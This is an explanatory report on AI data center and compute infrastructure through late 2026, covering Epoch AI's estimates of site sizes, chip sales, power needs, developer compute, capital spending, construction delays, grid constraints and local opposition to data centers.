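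If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, the researchers infer it from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier. A wrong guess can change the compute estimate without much effect on the power estimate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records an example from November 2026, when a new estimate of the chip mix at a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, cut the site's estimated compute from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its estimated IT power fell only from 199 to 197 MW.

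The researchers also estimate each site's cost by multiplying its IT power by a fixed $38 billion per gigawatt, about two-thirds of it for servers and networks. The cost figures, such as $31.2 billion for Abilene's 824 MW, are therefore not independent evidence of a site's size.

### The largest sites in late 2026

The five largest known AI data centers in the world are all in the United States:

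| Site | Location | Chip owner | Users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | New Albany, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
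| Fairwater Atlanta | Fayetteville, Georgia | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These five sites have 4.4 GW of IT power, 28% of the total for all 99. New Carlisle has about 26% more power than Abilene but 20% less compute, because its Amazon Trainium2 chips do fewer calculations per watt.

Epoch AI's sites are also distributed differently from the leasing market. Northern Virginia has 41% of CBRE's inventory, but Epoch AI covers only seven sites in all of Virginia, compared with 15 in Texas. This is consistent with JLL's finding that new construction has moved toward Texas.

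Some campuses probably appear in both the satellite count and brokers' totals, so adding the two would count them twice. The developer QTS built Fairwater Atlanta with Microsoft as its tenant, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. CBRE counted 1,803 MW in the Atlanta market at mid-2026. If that figure includes Fairwater, the campus could make up about a third of it.

The ranking also depends on what counts as one site. Epoch AI groups buildings that share a chip owner or operator and are usually less than 10 kilometers apart. The research firm SemiAnalysis combines campuses across a wider area. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus are the top two on its list. SemiAnalysis put the Columbus cluster above 1 GW, but only about 500 MW was for AI.

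"Owner" here means the owner of the chips, who may be renting the building. Epoch AI names a chip owner for 86 of 96 sites in its documentation but a user for only 71, and it marks some of those names as speculative, including Anthropic as the user of a 284 MW Amazon site in Mississippi (Epoch AI, *Amazon Madison Mega Site*). Contracts between AI developers and cloud companies often keep the location secret. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Amazon had spread its chips for Anthropic across Indiana, Mississippi and a previously undisclosed location in Pennsylvania. The database is therefore better evidence of how much AI compute a site has than of which developer is using it.

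### Growth of the largest site

The largest single site's compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Google's Papillion campus in Nebraska was the largest at the start of that period, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. New Carlisle became the largest in June 2025 with 300,000, and the lead changed several more times before Colossus 2 passed one million in June 2026. Colossus 2 reached 1,475,000 by late November, which implies a doubling time of 6.6 months since Papillion led, so the trend has held since Epoch AI published it.

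The estimate is based on only ten record-setting readings. The researchers tested it with 1,000 simulations, randomly varying each site's size and opening date within the likely error. Most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

The record for power capacity at a single AI data center has grown more slowly than the record for computing capacity, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the power record had doubled every ten months, rising from 237 MW at Papillion in August 2024 to about 950 MW at Colossus 2. The latest figure for Colossus 2 is 1,246 MW, which implies a doubling time of just under a year since Papillion.

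Known construction plans suggest slower growth. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Fairwater Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If the capacity record kept doubling every ten months, it would pass 4 GW by then. A record of 2,263 MW would mean it was doubling about every 20 months. A company could still expand a site or announce a larger one, but AI campuses this large take a year or more to build, and delays are more common than early openings.

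Compute at the largest site may also fall behind its trend. In June 2026 the researchers expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when they thought Meta's Hyperion campus and a site built by QTS in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would bring the record back to trend. In October they cut the projected compute at Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

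The largest site may not be the largest system for training a single model. Several users may share a campus, as they do at Colossus 2, and a developer can connect campuses to train one model, although this is still uncommon.

### From groundbreaking to one gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that large AI campuses take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power. These were mostly forecasts, since the leading sites were not expected to pass 1 GW until 2026. Five of them can now be checked against later site records. The table shows the month each site reached 1 GW, calculated from its IT power using a peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft and 1.4 for the others.

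| Site | Land clearing | First operation | Forecast for 1 GW | Reached 1 GW | Time from land clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 16 months |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 | 25 months |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026 (projected) | 29 months |
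| Prometheus | – | October 2025 | May 2026 | Not yet | – |
| Fairwater Atlanta | – | October 2025 | March 2026 | Not yet | – |

All five missed the forecast. Three were two to four months late, which is minor for projects of this size. Prometheus has about 0.8 GW of facility power, and Fairwater Atlanta, which the researchers had described as a borderline case, has slightly less. Some of the shortfall may come from revised estimates of the sites' size rather than slow construction. The dates are also approximate, because a site may pass 1 GW weeks before the next image or filing shows it.

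Colossus 2 was the fastest, partly because xAI started with an existing building. The company also installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. A developer that has to wait for a new building and a grid connection would probably take longer.

Builders broke ground at Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene between 15 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release, so the release could have influenced each decision to build. But Google began clearing land in Omaha in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and the first building there opened in April 2024.

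### The earlier dataset of AI supercomputers

Before the satellite project, researchers had compiled a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, mainly from company disclosures and media reports. It was published in April 2025 and covers 2019 to 2025. According to a summary reproduced by Human Progress, the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while their power and hardware costs doubled every year. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%.

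The leading AI systems were much smaller before the AI boom. Epoch AI lists Summit, a US government supercomputer, as the AI system that used the most power in January 2019, at 13 MW. xAI's first Colossus later reached 280 MW, and Colossus 2 now has about 96 times as much power as Summit had.

Growth appears to have sped up since 2024, with doubling times falling from nine months to seven for compute and from twelve months to ten for power. The evidence for this is weak, because the old compute growth rate of 2.5-fold a year falls inside the simulations' range of 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. Part of the difference could also come from a change of unit, since one dataset tracks supercomputers and the other tracks whole campuses, which may contain several separate systems. The two datasets do establish that the largest systems were growing very quickly for years before ChatGPT.

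### Missing sites and the growth of the total

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the AI compute operating worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It compares the compute at the sites it has found with worldwide compute estimated from chip sales, so an error in either figure changes the result.

Many of the missing sites are probably small. The researchers generally include a US site only if it will reach about 100 MW of IT power when complete, and they find smaller ones harder to detect. They also concentrate on data centers that opened in 2024 or later, which leaves out most AI chips in older buildings. They are less likely to have missed a very large campus, because its construction attracts attention and is easy to see from above. The database is therefore much more reliable for ranking the largest sites than for calculating a total.

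The database's total can't serve as a measure of growth either. In November 2025, the database had 13 US sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of the world total. Coverage rose to 26% in March 2026 and 44% across 86 sites in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Much of the increase came from finding data centers that were already running, so changes in the total reflect the researchers' progress as well as the industry's growth.

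The record for the largest site avoids that problem but measures computing power at only one location. Opening ten more campuses the size of Colossus 2 would greatly increase total AI compute without changing the record. The record can also grow faster than the total when companies concentrate their chips in fewer places. That may be happening now. Worldwide, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with 3.3-fold for the largest site.

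## Chip sales and company accounts

Chip makers' accounts cover nearly all of the world's AI compute, because a few companies sell most AI chips and their revenue is public. Epoch AI's satellite survey covers a little under half. From the accounts, Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them that year. The accounts don't show where the chips are or whether anyone has switched them on.

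### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its data center revenue every quarter and separates compute from networking equipment. Compute revenue comes mostly from the chips, with a few percent from software and cloud services.

| Nvidia fiscal year | Approximate period | Data center revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | February 2022 – January 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
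| 2024 | February 2023 – January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| 2025 | February 2024 – January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| 2026, first three quarters | February – October 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

Nvidia doesn't regularly say how much each chip brings in, so the researchers divide up the revenue using executives' remarks to investors. They take average prices from analysts and news reports, and then calculate for each model:

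H100-equivalents = revenue ÷ average price × (chip's speed ÷ H100's speed)

For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia sold 541,000 of its B300 chips at about $43,000 each, or $23.3 billion in all. A B300 is about 2.53 times as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers:

$23.3 billion ÷ $43,000 × 2.53 ≈ 1.37 million H100-equivalents

The same calculation for all of Nvidia's main AI chips that quarter gives 2.37 million. The figures in the revenue column are estimated chip counts multiplied by average prices.

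| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,000 | 1,367,000 |
| B200 | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 877,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 127,000 | 127,000 |
| H20, a slower chip for China | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,000 | 3,000 |

A B300 cost more than an H100 but only about $17,000 per H100-equivalent, so a dollar spent on B300s bought almost 50% more compute than a dollar spent on H100s. Revenue growth therefore understates growth in compute.

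Nvidia's data center revenue has since reached $89.0 billion a quarter, Forkast reported in August 2026. If 83% of that was compute revenue and every chip was a B300 sold at the 2025 price, Nvidia sold about 1.7 million chips in the quarter, or 4.3 million H100-equivalents. That would be 1.8 times the total in the table, which is from about ten months earlier.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Both totals exclude China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The combined chip counts are close, but Huang's figures imply about 8% more compute because they include more Blackwell chips, each of which counts for about two and a half Hoppers.

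Other companies disclose less. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. To estimate how many TPUs Google buys, the researchers estimate how much it pays Broadcom, then divide by a price per chip based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, they rely on outside analysts.

Amazon's Trainium chips have been the hardest to count. Epoch AI estimated in its January 2026 data that Amazon received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites a later disclosure from Amazon that it had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026. Some of the difference could be chips awaiting installation, but the original estimate was probably too high. The difference is about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, which is a small share of the world total but a large share of Amazon's.

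Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the typical margin of error for one chip in one quarter at about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Its total leaves out smaller chip makers and some in-house designs, such as Meta's, which Epoch thinks together make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

### Growth in the total and in quarterly additions

Chip makers sold about ten times as much AI compute in the third quarter of 2025 as they had two years earlier. The figures below are sums of Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates, in H100-equivalents.

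| Third quarter of | Nvidia | All companies covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | 74,000 |
| 2023 | 343,000 | 394,000 |
| 2024 | 832,000 | 1,361,000 |
| 2025 | 2,373,000 | 3,892,000 |

The last column overstates growth slightly, because the data add Google in late 2022 and Amazon, AMD and Huawei in 2024.

Epoch AI has published two growth rates from these data. In January 2026 it estimated that total AI compute had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold), doubling every seven months. In October it reported that quarterly additions had grown roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, the latter a doubling every nine months.

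The first rate describes the installed total and the second describes additions to it, but the researchers calculated both from quarterly sales. They fitted the 3.3-fold trend to the amount sold each quarter and applied it to the total, which is reasonable if sales grow at a steady rate for several years. The newer finding shows that sales instead grew exceptionally fast in one year and more slowly afterward. This is consistent with the older finding, because one year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages 3.35-fold a year.

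When growth in yearly additions of compute slows, the total keeps growing faster than additions for a while. Suppose chip makers sell 1 unit of compute in the first year, 6 in the second, 15 in the third and 37.5 in the fourth. Additions grow 6-fold in the second year, then 2.5-fold in each of the next two. The total rises from 7 units in the second year to 22 in the third and 59.5 in the fourth, growing 3.1-fold and then 2.7-fold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated a similar pattern for 2025, when the world total tripled and additions grew 2.7-fold.

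Growth was still close to that pace in late 2026. In November, Epoch AI estimated that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the total grows that much over all of 2026, it will reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of December. Google's TPU shipments rose to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, about 2.5 times the estimate for a year earlier.

There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI found them statistically insignificant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

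These growth rates also depend on measuring compute in 8-bit arithmetic. Running AI agents relies heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, and newer systems have improved more on both than on 8-bit arithmetic. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold on an index that includes these factors, in the same year that 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

### The 30 GW estimate

Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW of facility power, close to the peak demand of New York State. It calculated the total rated power of the chips from the number sold of each type, then multiplied by 2.5. The chips themselves therefore account for about 12 GW, and the rest covers other server parts, networking, cooling and electrical losses.

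The 2.5 multiplier comes from a data center full of Nvidia's GB200 systems. Each GB200 chip is rated at 1,200 watts and needs about 2,090 watts of IT power, including its share of the server and network. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.4 gives about 2,930 watts, or 2.4 times the chip's rating.

The multiplier varies with the chip and the building's PUE. A GB200 in a hyperscaler's building with a PUE of 1.2 needs 2.1 times its rated power. An H100, which has a larger server overhead, needs 2.9 times its rating at a PUE of 1.4. Applied to all 12 GW, these multipliers would give a range of 25 to 35 GW.

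The estimate is a maximum, since it assumes every chip runs at full power at once. It isn't directly comparable with Berkeley Lab's 27 GW for 2025, which is the average draw of all US data centers, including those that do no AI work.

Nvidia's revenue also includes chips that weren't running yet. Nvidia usually records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Someone then has to build the server, ship it, install it and connect it. The neocloud CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery, though by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

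If the average delay was one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. If it was two quarters, only 12 million were. The delay has a large effect because sales are growing fast, so a large share of all chips sold is recent. Scaling the power estimate in the same way gives roughly 24 GW or 18 GW, respectively, for the chips that were running. The true figures would be slightly higher because the newest chips need less power per H100-equivalent. Retirements would lower them, since the sales data include chips that owners have scrapped, but most chips sold since 2022 are probably still in service.

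### Location and ownership

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is physically located in the United States and about 10% in China. The estimates are based on customs records and domestic production, and the Chinese share includes chips made in China. North America's share must be at least 72%, since it also includes Canada and Mexico.

Applying the US share to the 30 GW estimate gives about 22 GW of facility power for chips sold to US sites through 2025. If chips started running one quarter after they were sold, those in operation would account for about 17 GW of that. Both figures assume that chips in the United States need as much power per H100-equivalent as chips elsewhere.

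Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This figure is close to the US share by coincidence. A chip that Microsoft owns in Ireland counts toward the hyperscalers' share but not the US share, while a chip that CoreWeave owns in Texas counts only toward the US share.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns that compute to the cloud companies.

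### What frontier developers use

The five developers with the most compute were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own statement of 1.9 GW |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Estimated share of Google's chips |
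| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo that put it at 1.4 GW |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | Known data centers |

The total is 38% of the world's running AI compute with a one-quarter delay, or about half with a two-quarter delay. The rest goes to smaller developers, image and video models, scientific work, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. Total AI compute is therefore a poor measure of frontier AI compute, even though both have grown quickly.

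OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its power capacity over several years. Its year-end figures were 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and 1.9 GW for 2025. The researchers convert these to 103,000, 386,000 and 1,743,000 H100-equivalents by assuming that OpenAI added chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, after a short delay. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled each year, while its compute roughly quadrupled because its chips became more efficient.

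OpenAI didn't say whether it meant IT power or facility power, but the researchers put a 90% probability on IT power. If it meant facility power, its compute at the end of 2025 would be only slightly more than 1 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate based on spending supports the IT power reading. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at typical rental prices would pay for about 1.64 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

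The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. In its memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of its own, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and Amazon's and Google's chips are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. OpenAI could also have misjudged its competitor's capacity.

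Google and Meta own plenty of chips but use many of them for other things. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine learning compute served cloud customers in 2025. The researchers guess that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. The 35% and 57% figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Google had an estimated 3.4 million H100-equivalents running, so DeepMind's share comes to about 1.6 million.

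In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference and half for research and development, which includes training. Research and development had a larger share in 2024, and most of that compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs for its models. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025. The other three developers have disclosed too little for a similar breakdown.

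Anthropic's computing costs reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimated, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Outside forecasters predicted in May that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. These are forecasts, unlike the year-end figures OpenAI reported for 2023 to 2025.

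Frontier developers can increase their compute faster than the industry only until they are using most of its chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. After that, they can't keep quadrupling their compute unless chip makers expand supply at the same rate.

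### The largest training runs

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, it doubles in just over five months. The largest training run known as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers have disclosed little about many models since early 2025, so the recent growth rate is uncertain and larger runs have probably taken place.

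A training run's compute depends on time as well as on chips:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

For example, 100,000 H100s running at 30% of peak speed would need about 98 days to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips if developers use a larger share of their chips for one model or train for longer.

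The same arithmetic shows that one training run may need only a small part of a developer's compute. At 30% of peak speed, all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed 5 × 10²⁶ operations in under six days.

### Hyperscalers' capital spending

Epoch AI reported that capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers quadrupled between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and early 2026. Capital spending covers long-lived assets such as land, buildings and servers. It was growing about 70% a year in 2025, and the companies told investors to expect similar growth in 2026. In June, Epoch AI projected that this spending would exceed the companies' cash from operations in the third quarter, which would leave them more dependent on savings or borrowing.

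AI made up a small part of this spending in 2022. Nvidia's compute revenue from all customers was only about $11 billion in the fiscal year that began that February. By May 2026, Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year. In the United States, investment in data centers, computing hardware and networks reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its share before the AI boom.

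Compute grows faster than spending because chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 70% more money should buy 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2 times as much compute. Additions of compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025, possibly because a larger share of the money went to chips or because companies outside the big five increased their spending faster. For additions to quadruple every year at the same rate of chip improvement, spending would have to triple every year. Starting from $1 trillion, spending could not keep tripling for long unless the economy grew much faster.

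Hyperscalers' accounts don't consistently separate AI chips from buildings, but prices allow an estimate. About two-thirds of Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power is for servers and networks. One gigawatt can run about 478,000 GB200 chips at 2,090 watts each. At $37,000 per chip, they would cost $17.7 billion:

| Part of an AI data center | Cost per GW of IT power | Share |
|---|---|---|
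| AI chips | About $18 billion | 47% |
| Other server and network equipment | About $8 billion | 20% |
| Land, buildings, power and cooling | About $13 billion | 33% |

This applies to a new AI site, not to a hyperscaler's whole budget, which also covers ordinary servers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. The balance can also shift from year to year, because a company has to pay for land and construction before it can install any chips, and it will probably replace the chips several times during the building's life.

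At $38 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion would pay for about 26 GW of IT power. That is a rough estimate of how much the industry could be adding worldwide each year, but much of the 2026 spending is for sites that will open later.

Hyperscalers' spending also leaves out part of the market. Forkast reported that 45% of Nvidia's data center revenue in its August 2026 results, about $40 billion, came from a category that covers AI cloud companies, industry, other businesses and governments. Sales in that category grew 138% in a year. When a hyperscaler rents chips from a neocloud, the neocloud usually records the capital spending. Joint ventures can also move assets out of a hyperscaler's accounts, as with Meta's Hyperion campus.

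Adding up different companies' accounts counts some chips more than once. When Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia and rents them to OpenAI, the same chips appear as revenue for Nvidia, as capital spending for Microsoft and as a cloud bill for OpenAI.

Company filings give little detail about where capital spending goes. Hyperscalers report it as a worldwide total. Their annual reports usually divide property or other long-lived assets between the United States and other countries, but those figures combine data centers with offices and other property, and they fall as the assets depreciate. The reports don't give megawatts or divide the US total by state. A few filings are more specific, including the SpaceX document that gave the number of chips and the power at Colossus 2. For most sites, researchers still need permits, satellite images or utility records to connect the spending to a place.

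## Whether planned capacity is built and leased capacity is used

Developers finish many announced data centers late and never build others. Tenants may lease capacity months or years before they use it. Fewer chips may therefore be running than announced or leased capacity suggests.

### How much capacity opens on time

In spring 2026, news outlets widely repeated a claim that half of the US data centers due that year would be late or canceled. The data came from Sightline Climate, a research firm since renamed Currence. It tracked 777 projects above 50 MW announced worldwide since January 2024. Sightline Climate (2026) listed at least 16 GW due in 2026 but found only about 5 GW of it under construction, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months. The firm expected 30% to 50% of the large data centers due that year to be late, according to Latitude Media (2026).

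Sightline's figures for 2025 are less alarming. Of the 110 projects due that year, 26% were late, and Sightline had counted only nine cancellations. Newer and smaller developers had the most trouble.

In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rejected that claim, arguing that Sightline's list leans toward speculative projects that were never likely to open in 2026. They track data centers for the research firm SemiAnalysis, using local filings and satellite images. By their count, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Over six months, their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for hyperscalers' own buildings and less than 5% for colocation. However, SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, and its stability doesn't show that it is accurate.

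JLL's counts support the objection. Builders finished more than 3.7 GW in the Dallas-Fort Worth and Austin–San Antonio markets in the first half of 2026, about three-quarters of what Sightline had found under construction worldwide for the whole year. Sightline's starting date probably explains some of the shortfall, since its sample would not include a data center announced in 2023 and finished in 2026.

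The satellite analytics firm SynMax also found far more construction. Its *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 US projects due in 2025, which it checked weekly. These projects made up 9 GW of the about 11 GW that SynMax says the country added that year. Typical building times were five months shorter than forecasters had assumed, but that result applies only to projects that had started, and SynMax left extreme delays out of its medians.

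Developers originally claimed that nearly 600 US projects with more than 30 GW would open in 2026. By April, SynMax expected about a third of that, or about 200 projects and 10 GW. That third is close to the share that Sightline found under construction, so the two firms roughly agree about how unreliable announcements are but disagree about how much is being built. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* later reported that SynMax had warned that some major sites would be more than three months late, which the companies denied.

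A data center can be built quickly and still miss its schedule. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a New Jersey campus for the neocloud Nebius. The developer planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months and have 100 MW ready by the end of 2025, but only about 25 MW was running in mid-December. The first 50 MW probably took 10 or 11 months, which is still fast for the industry.

Trackers can also exaggerate a delay by listing a campus's full capacity under the year its first building is due. The developer Cloudburst planned to open 50 MW of a 1.2 GW campus in Texas in 2026, but some public estimates listed all 1.2 GW for that year. A delay to the 50 MW would therefore appear 24 times its actual size.

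Late projects don't necessarily reduce the amount that opens in a year, because projects held over from the previous year replace some of those that slip into the next. Sightline itself counted nearly 6 GW opening in 2025, a record for its sample, and expected 2026 to exceed it, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Outright failure is a separate matter. Under its new name, the firm estimates that developers will never build roughly half of the US capacity they have announced, according to CTVC's *The IPO boom is back, baby!*

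### Grid connections and electrical equipment

Power is the most common cause of delay. CBRE's research director, Gordon Dolven, said power and electrical equipment were still the main problem, CIO Dive reported. A new site may need an upgraded or new transmission line, or more generation on the grid. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait for a grid connection at 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas.

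Utilities expect to deliver power to data centers about two years later than hyperscalers want it, according to a Bloom Energy survey summarized in Energy Central's *The 2026 Data Center Power Report* (2026). Bloom benefits from that finding because it sells fuel cells to companies that don't want to wait for grid power.

Waiting for electrical equipment can delay a site that already has a grid connection. Transformers lower the grid's high voltage to a level the building can use, and switchgear controls the circuits and cuts them off in a fault. Most critical items take more than a year to arrive, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Suppliers quote three to five years for tap-changer bushings, small insulated fittings that a large transformer can't ship without. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have orders for their main equipment lines covering the next three to four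 years. Hitachi Energy announced a new factory in Virginia in September 2025 but doesn't expect to open it until 2028.

Buyers reserve a place in these queues by paying in advance. Hyperscalers can order transformers before they finish designing a building, while a new developer may not have the money until it finds a tenant. This helps explain why Sightline found the worst delays among newcomers.

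### How on-site power shortens the wait

A developer can avoid part of the wait by generating electricity on site with gas turbines, engines or fuel cells. The data center can then open before the utility connects it, and the generators can later serve as backup or add to the grid supply. The developer still has to obtain the generators, an air permit and enough gas.

Only 3% of data centers due in 2026 planned to use only on-site power, according to Latitude Media, and more than half planned to use the grid. But on-site and hybrid projects tend to be larger. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported that they made up fewer than 10% of announced projects but nearly half of the capacity.

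Plans for on-site gas power are even less certain than plans for data centers. By mid-2026, developers were planning 189 GW of on-site gas power for US data centers, roughly twice as much as six months earlier, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026). The planned capacity is more than double Texas' record peak electricity demand. Jenny Martos, who compiled the figures for Global Energy Monitor, said it was "nearly impossible" to tell which proposals were realistic.

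Oracle's planned campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows that projects that try to avoid the grid can face other obstacles. Its developer, STACK Infrastructure, planned two separate gas power systems. Each would emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter pollution rules. State regulators calculated that the systems could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The regulators received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing.

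In April 2026, Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and proposed fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons. But fuel cells also need gas, and the pipeline the campus depended on had not been built. The state had refused to let the pipeline cross public land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029.

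### Local opposition and the November 2026 votes

CBRE now ranks community opposition alongside power as a limit on development. In one Michigan township, for example, the developers of a proposed $1 billion data center withdrew their rezoning request in December 2025 after months of protest over water, electricity and secrecy. The township then stopped accepting new proposals for six months.

In April 2026, Port Washington, Wisconsin, became the first US city to pass a referendum against data centers, by about two to one, according to Katzenberger (2026), *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*. Monterey Park, California, then approved a permanent ban with 88% of the vote, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

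On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives Redbud Consulting's count of 45. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, which voted 325 to 105 against tighter rules for large developments.

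These measures included bans, limits on megawatts and zoning referendums, but also nonbinding advisory questions (Redbud Consulting, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). Many apply only to later projects. The Harwood measure would have required independent reviews and public hearings, but it would not have applied to the campus that Applied Digital was already building there (Greenwood, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, 2026). Port Washington's referendum likewise restricts future data centers. The votes will therefore have little effect on capacity in 2026 or 2027, but more on where developers can build after that.

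Knuhtsen and colleagues argued in June that bans mostly fall on places with little existing or planned data center capacity. Four Indiana counties that had paused construction had no data centers, and Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. They also noted that developers who expect to lose a vote often withdraw and move elsewhere, so opposition may relocate capacity without reducing the national total.

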